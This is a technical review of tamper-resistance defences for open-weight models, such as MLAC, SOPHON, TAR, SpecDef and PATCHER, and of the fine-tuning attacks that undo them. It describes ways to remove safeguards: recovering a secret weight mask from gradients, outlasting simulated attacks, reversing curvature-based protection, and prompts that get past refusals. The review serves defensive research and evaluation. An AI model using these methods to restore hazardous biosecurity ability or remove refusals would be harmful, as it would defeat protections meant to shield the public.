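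Later methods have a similar weakness. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, though not SOPHON, against attacks that differed from the simulated one. Protection weakened substantially when the attacker used different images, reworded the captions or raised the learning rate. Training the defence against the attacker's actual learning rate did not restore protection, so SOPHON's random sampling of learning rates may help less than it seems to.

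### Accuracy below chance

In Deng and colleagues' tests of different learning rates and batch sizes, the protected model often scored about 1% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, while guessing would give 10%. A model can score that far below chance only if its answers depend in some way on the correct ones, which suggests that some information about the labels survived the protection.

Inverse cross-entropy is a likely cause, since it rewards the model for ruling out the correct class, while the uniform loss rewards guessing. In SOPHON's published code, the two losses have separate training scripts and produce separate models, so the 1% and 10% results may come from different models. Deng and colleagues don't identify in the paper which loss produced which table.

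How much an adversary could recover is uncertain. Swapping the labels works with two classes, but with ten, discarding the model's answer and guessing among the other nine gives only 11% accuracy. The adversary would do far better if the correct class reliably received the lowest score, or if the model always made the same substitutions, such as calling every cat a ship. MLAC's calibration step would detect some of these patterns, but Deng and colleagues reported no such check. They did train a new final layer on one protected model's frozen features. It reached only 10.4% accuracy, so at least that model's features held little that a simple classifier could use.

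The SOPHON team may not have known about calibration. SOPHON cites MAML and several papers on non-transferable learning, but not the MLAC paper, which had appeared the previous year. The two methods have the same basic design, and Li and colleagues place them in one line of research, but there is no evidence that SOPHON was based directly on MLAC. Both teams could have arrived at the design by reversing MAML.

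### Blocking without examples of the blocked task

Like MLAC, SOPHON needs data for the blocked task, and some of that data, such as child sexual abuse images, is illegal to collect in most countries. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this requirement unrealistic. Their alternative, Private Mask Pre-Training, needs no such data because it tries to make all unauthorised fine-tuning work badly.

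The developer begins with a short warm-up run and notes which 70% of the weights have the largest gradients. Once that selection hardly changes from step to step, the developer fixes it as a secret list called the mask. Pre-training then updates only the weights in the mask. The remaining 30% keep their random starting values but are still used in every calculation. After training, the developer publishes all the weights without the mask.

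Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask will change both groups of weights. The researchers argue that the trained model tolerates small changes to the weights on the list but is sensitive to changes in the others, so ordinary fine-tuning disrupts what it has learned. Their mathematical argument assumes this sensitivity and measures the success of fine-tuning by the loss on the original pre-training data, whereas an adversary cares about performance on the new task.

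In the experiments, the mask only partly suppressed the gains from fine-tuning. The researchers pre-trained two language models with about 1.1 billion parameters each, one with the mask and one without, and fine-tuned all their weights on standard language tests. The masked model reached 76.0% accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive, compared with 83.1% for the ordinary model. At deciding whether a passage answers a question, the masked model reached 63.8% and the ordinary model 79.4%. Both models started near 50%, so on the film reviews the masked model gained about 25 points and the ordinary model 32.

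Those starting scores also undermine the claim that the method preserves the model's abilities. Questions on both tests have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the models had little ability to lose. They had been trained on only about 164 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while released models of this size are often trained on trillions.

The protection also depends on keeping the mask secret. The researchers argue that an adversary couldn't identify the frozen weights from their gradients, but they assume the adversary doesn't know what share of the weights is frozen or how the gradients of frozen and unfrozen weights differ. Their measurements show that near-zero gradients belong mostly to frozen weights, so a better-informed adversary could start by looking for those gradients. An adversary who could reproduce the random starting values could also look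 for weights that had never changed.

A developer can give the mask to trusted users, and in the researchers' tests, fine-tuning with it matched or beat fine-tuning without it. Honest users who don't have the mask face the same handicap as adversaries, and if the mask leaked even once, the handicap would be gone for everyone.

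## From small models to large language models: what was kept, what changed and how long the resistance lasts

MLAC and SOPHON were designed to stop small models from learning something new. A large language model often has the unwanted ability before fine-tuning. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answers 70.5% of the biosecurity questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), where guessing would give 25%. These questions test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything hazardous in itself. A defender therefore has to suppress the ability first and then stop fine-tuning from restoring it.

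In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to make large language models resist harmful fine-tuning. The paper cites both MLAC and SOPHON, and its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), keeps the two parts that they share, a simulated fine-tuning attack and a term that preserves the model's other abilities. The researchers changed most of the details and tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, which is about 1,800 times the size of BERT-tiny, the model used to test MLAC.

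### How TAR works

TAR begins with a safeguard called random mapping, in which the defender trains the model on biology text until its internal representation of each token lines up with a fixed random vector. Random mapping alone cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average. When the researchers trained only against simulated attacks, accuracy was 47.3% before an attack and 35.5% after one. The accuracy after an attack was almost the same as for the full method. Random mapping therefore suppresses the knowledge in the released model, while training against simulated attacks provides nearly all the resistance.

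The main stage of training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where L_TR scores the attacked copy, L_retain protects the model's other abilities, and the two λ constants weight them. Each of the 750 rounds simulates an attack of 64 steps. Like SOPHON, TAR uses first-order gradients to save computation. It also scores several points along one attack, for example every fourth step, which gives the defender attacks of many lengths for the price of one. Even so, training needed eight 80 GB graphics processors.

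The retention term has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on a harmless text x. The other part is the squared distance between the model's internal representations of that text, h, and those it had before this stage of training. Keeping the representations steady over varied text suits a general-purpose model better than the approach of MLAC and SOPHON, which protect a single retained task.

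### Why TAR dropped MLAC's loss

MLAC raises the attacker's prediction loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, then fell and stayed low for the rest, so the defence would hardly hinder an attacker.

MLAC probably encourages these early spikes in the loss because it averages the loss over all the steps. Suppose the losses after four steps are 11, 3, 2 and 2 (invented figures), which average 4.5. A model that held the loss at 4 throughout would be much harder to attack but would get a lower score. MLAC's experiment left little room for such spikes because calibration capped the loss at 0.69. But for Llama-3, the researchers used a cap of about 11.76 to stop training from diverging. This is the natural logarithm of 128,256, the number of tokens the model chooses among.

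TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions,

$$H(p)=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

where p_v is the probability that the copy gives to token v. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, an outcome that SOPHON's uniform loss also rewards. By the end of TAR training, entropy stayed high through the whole simulated attack. The researchers' explanation is that an attacker can't reduce the prediction loss while the predictions remain evenly spread. That is an intuition, supported by their loss curves, and it doesn't fully explain why averaged entropy avoids the early spike when averaged prediction loss does not.

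### What the protection achieved and what it cost

The researchers attacked each protected model with 26 fine-tuning procedures of 500 steps each. They also adapted MLAC and SOPHON to language models as baselines. They measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, excluding the subjects closest to biosecurity.

| Model | General ability before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
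|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3-8B | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Adapted MLAC | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| Adapted SOPHON | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

TAR removed about three-quarters of the unprotected model's margin over guessing. With four other methods, none of which simulated an attack, accuracy after attack was between 61.3% and 66.0%. TAR also lowered general ability by 12.6 points, a severe loss for a model that people would download for general use. A gentler setting kept general ability at 62.5% and let accuracy after attack rise to 39.9%, which looks like the better trade-off.

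SOPHON's 28.3% is lower than TAR's score only because the adapted model scored close to chance on everything. The researchers tuned the method heavily but never got a usable model. Adapted MLAC kept more general ability, but attacks restored much of its biosecurity knowledge. It did better on chemistry, where accuracy after attack was 33.6%, compared with 47.8% for the unprotected model.

These baselines are a weak test of the original methods. The MLAC version capped the loss, with no mention of the calibration step. The SOPHON version used inverse cross-entropy, although SOPHON's uniform loss is much closer to the entropy loss that worked for TAR.

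TAR's headline figure of 35.2% is an average accuracy across attacks, but an adversary can choose the most effective one. TAR held accuracy near 25% against nearly all the attacks, so a few must have raised it far higher. An earlier version of TAR failed against one kind of attack that was missing from its training. When the researchers added a short version of that attack to the training, accuracy after the full-length attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can fix a known weakness this way, but only before they release the model.

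A version of TAR for preserving refusals achieved much less. After both models were fine-tuned on harmful conversations, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time against the protected model, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama-3. Before fine-tuning, the prompts succeeded more often against the protected model (31.4%) than against ordinary Llama-3 (14.7%).

When TAR kept biosecurity accuracy low, the attack also left the model with low general accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem but acknowledge that it could affect honest users whose data happens to include some of the blocked material. Fine-tuning on unrelated material worked. Training on economics texts raised economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and biosecurity accuracy by only two points.

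Some later methods, such as SEAM, cause this kind of damage on purpose. Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, SEAM trains the model so that its gradients for harmful and general tasks oppose each other. A small gradient step of size η that reduces the harmful loss L_h changes the general loss L_c by about −η∇L_h·∇L_c. Because the gradients oppose each other, their dot product is negative and the general loss rises, so the model should become less useful as it learns harmful answers. Henderson and colleagues used "self-destructing" in a milder sense, in which the model only has to deny the adversary a head start.

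### How many steps the resistance survives

TAR's resistance lasts longer than the 64-step attacks simulated during training. Simulating longer attacks, from 8 up to 64 steps, made the resistance last longer. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps. Outside researchers then found that results at that length depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug that made their test attacks reuse example orders from the defender's training. After they fixed it, the resistance held for 500 steps in all five repeats and became erratic after that.

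Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured much shorter delays. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates and counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions passed 60%, stopping at about 510. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model | Lowest rate | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest rate |
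|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| GradDiff (unlearning) | over 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, TAR was still at 30.7% when the test stopped. At the other rates, it lasted between 66 and 126 steps, roughly two and a half to four times as long as ELM, a plain unlearning method. But GradDiff, another unlearning method with no simulated attack, lasted about as long as TAR, although its results varied widely between runs. The table therefore provides little evidence that simulated attacks caused the extra delay.

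This was a new test on a newer version of Llama, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the TAR paper, where the unprotected model started at 70.5% rather than 48.2%. Still, TAR resisted most 500-step attacks in its developers' tests but failed within about 130 steps in this one, so it is very sensitive to the details of the attack.

### Why slowing an attacker has limits

Rosati and colleagues also considered what could make fine-tuning slow in principle. For a well-behaved (convex) loss, the best methods that use only gradients are guaranteed to get within ε of the lowest loss once the number of steps k satisfies

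$$k\ge\sqrt{\frac{2L\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

Here θ₀ are the released weights, θ* are the weights the attacker is trying to reach, and L is the sharpest curvature of the loss. Large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply, so the attacker has to take more steps, each smaller. Quadrupling L roughly doubles the number of steps in this guarantee.

A defender could try to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ*, but this would help little. Pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes relatively little compute.

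A defender could also place the weights where gradient descent gets stuck in a poor solution, a bad local minimum. Henderson and colleagues pictured MLAC working roughly this way. But Rosati and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that such minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Finding one is computationally intractable, and an attacker may be able to escape it anyway. MLAC's result on BERT-tiny stands, but these problems are a good reason to doubt that its supposed mechanism would protect a much larger model for long.

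The remaining option is curvature, which the paper's own method, SpecDef, sharply increases while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. At high enough SpecDef settings, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate tested. This also happens when the fine-tuning task is harmless, so SpecDef blocks fine-tuning in general rather than for a selected task.

They then proved that an attacker who understands this kind of protection can restore fast training, and that the resources needed grow only linearly with the size of the model. In a test on a language model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef meant training a model about four times as large. Making the protection a hundred times stronger raised this only to about ten times as large, so a defender can't stop such an attacker just by increasing the protection's strength.

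The researchers apply this limit to a broad class of methods that slow convergence. Their proof concerns methods that raise curvature through the weights, whereas TAR tries to keep the attacker's loss on a high plateau. The relearning results are therefore more direct evidence about TAR than the proof is. The researchers still think slowing convergence is useful when nobody is trying to defeat it, for example to keep a customer from accidentally removing a model's safeguards.

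### Longer attacks and longer simulations

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They classified fifteen defences and applied six of them to four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned every protected model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, an automated judge scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and 600 ordinary questions tested its general capability.

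In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the protection made almost no difference after three passes through the data. The six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

The exceptions came with damage to the model. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 on Zephyr, one of the four models, but the protected Zephyr scored only 0.425 for capability at release, compared with 0.664 without protection. On another model, Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 under VAA while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving the attacker with a barely usable model. CTRAP, which is designed to make harmful training destroy capability, did less damage to the attacker's model. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose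 from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

The study did not include MLAC, TAR or SEAM. Two of the six defences it tested simulate an attack, but only for a single step, so their failure is weaker evidence against methods that simulate dozens of steps. Each setting was run only once, but the consistency across models and defences is hard to attribute to chance.

An obvious response is to simulate longer attacks. TAR can't easily do so because it runs a new simulation for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method, PATCHER. It simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector" δ, and reuses that vector for the next 1,000 updates. Each update reduces

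$$\alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α, normally 0.5, balances the attacked and unattacked versions. Repeating the cycle 15 times takes 4,500 simulated steps. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

The argument for longer simulations rests on a bound for σ, the relative error in the gradient that the defender follows:

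$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{real}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{real}}-T_{\text{sim}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

T_real and T_sim are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, η is the learning rate, and the other constants describe how the gradients behave. A longer simulation shrinks the bracketed difference, and reusing the attack vector adds only to the smaller η² part. But the attacker chooses the length of the real attack, and the term M₋T_real grows with that length whatever the defender does.

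The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. Afterwards, PATCHER's model complied with 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training, possibly because its settings were poorly suited to this model.

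PATCHER's advantage depended heavily on the attacker's data. The 18.2% came from an attack that used other examples in the same harmful collection the defender had trained on. With a different collection, Toxic-DPO, compliance reached 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but going beyond 300 helped less, so longer simulations alone are unlikely to be enough.

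Other researchers found similar limits. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) reported that their defence, BECON, kept harmful answers to 1% after five passes through the attacker's data, but harmful answers reached 52.5% after a hundred passes, close to TAR's 54.9%. Li and colleagues tried mismatched attacks, mostly on image models, and in some of them protected models relearned the blocked ability at least as well as unprotected ones.
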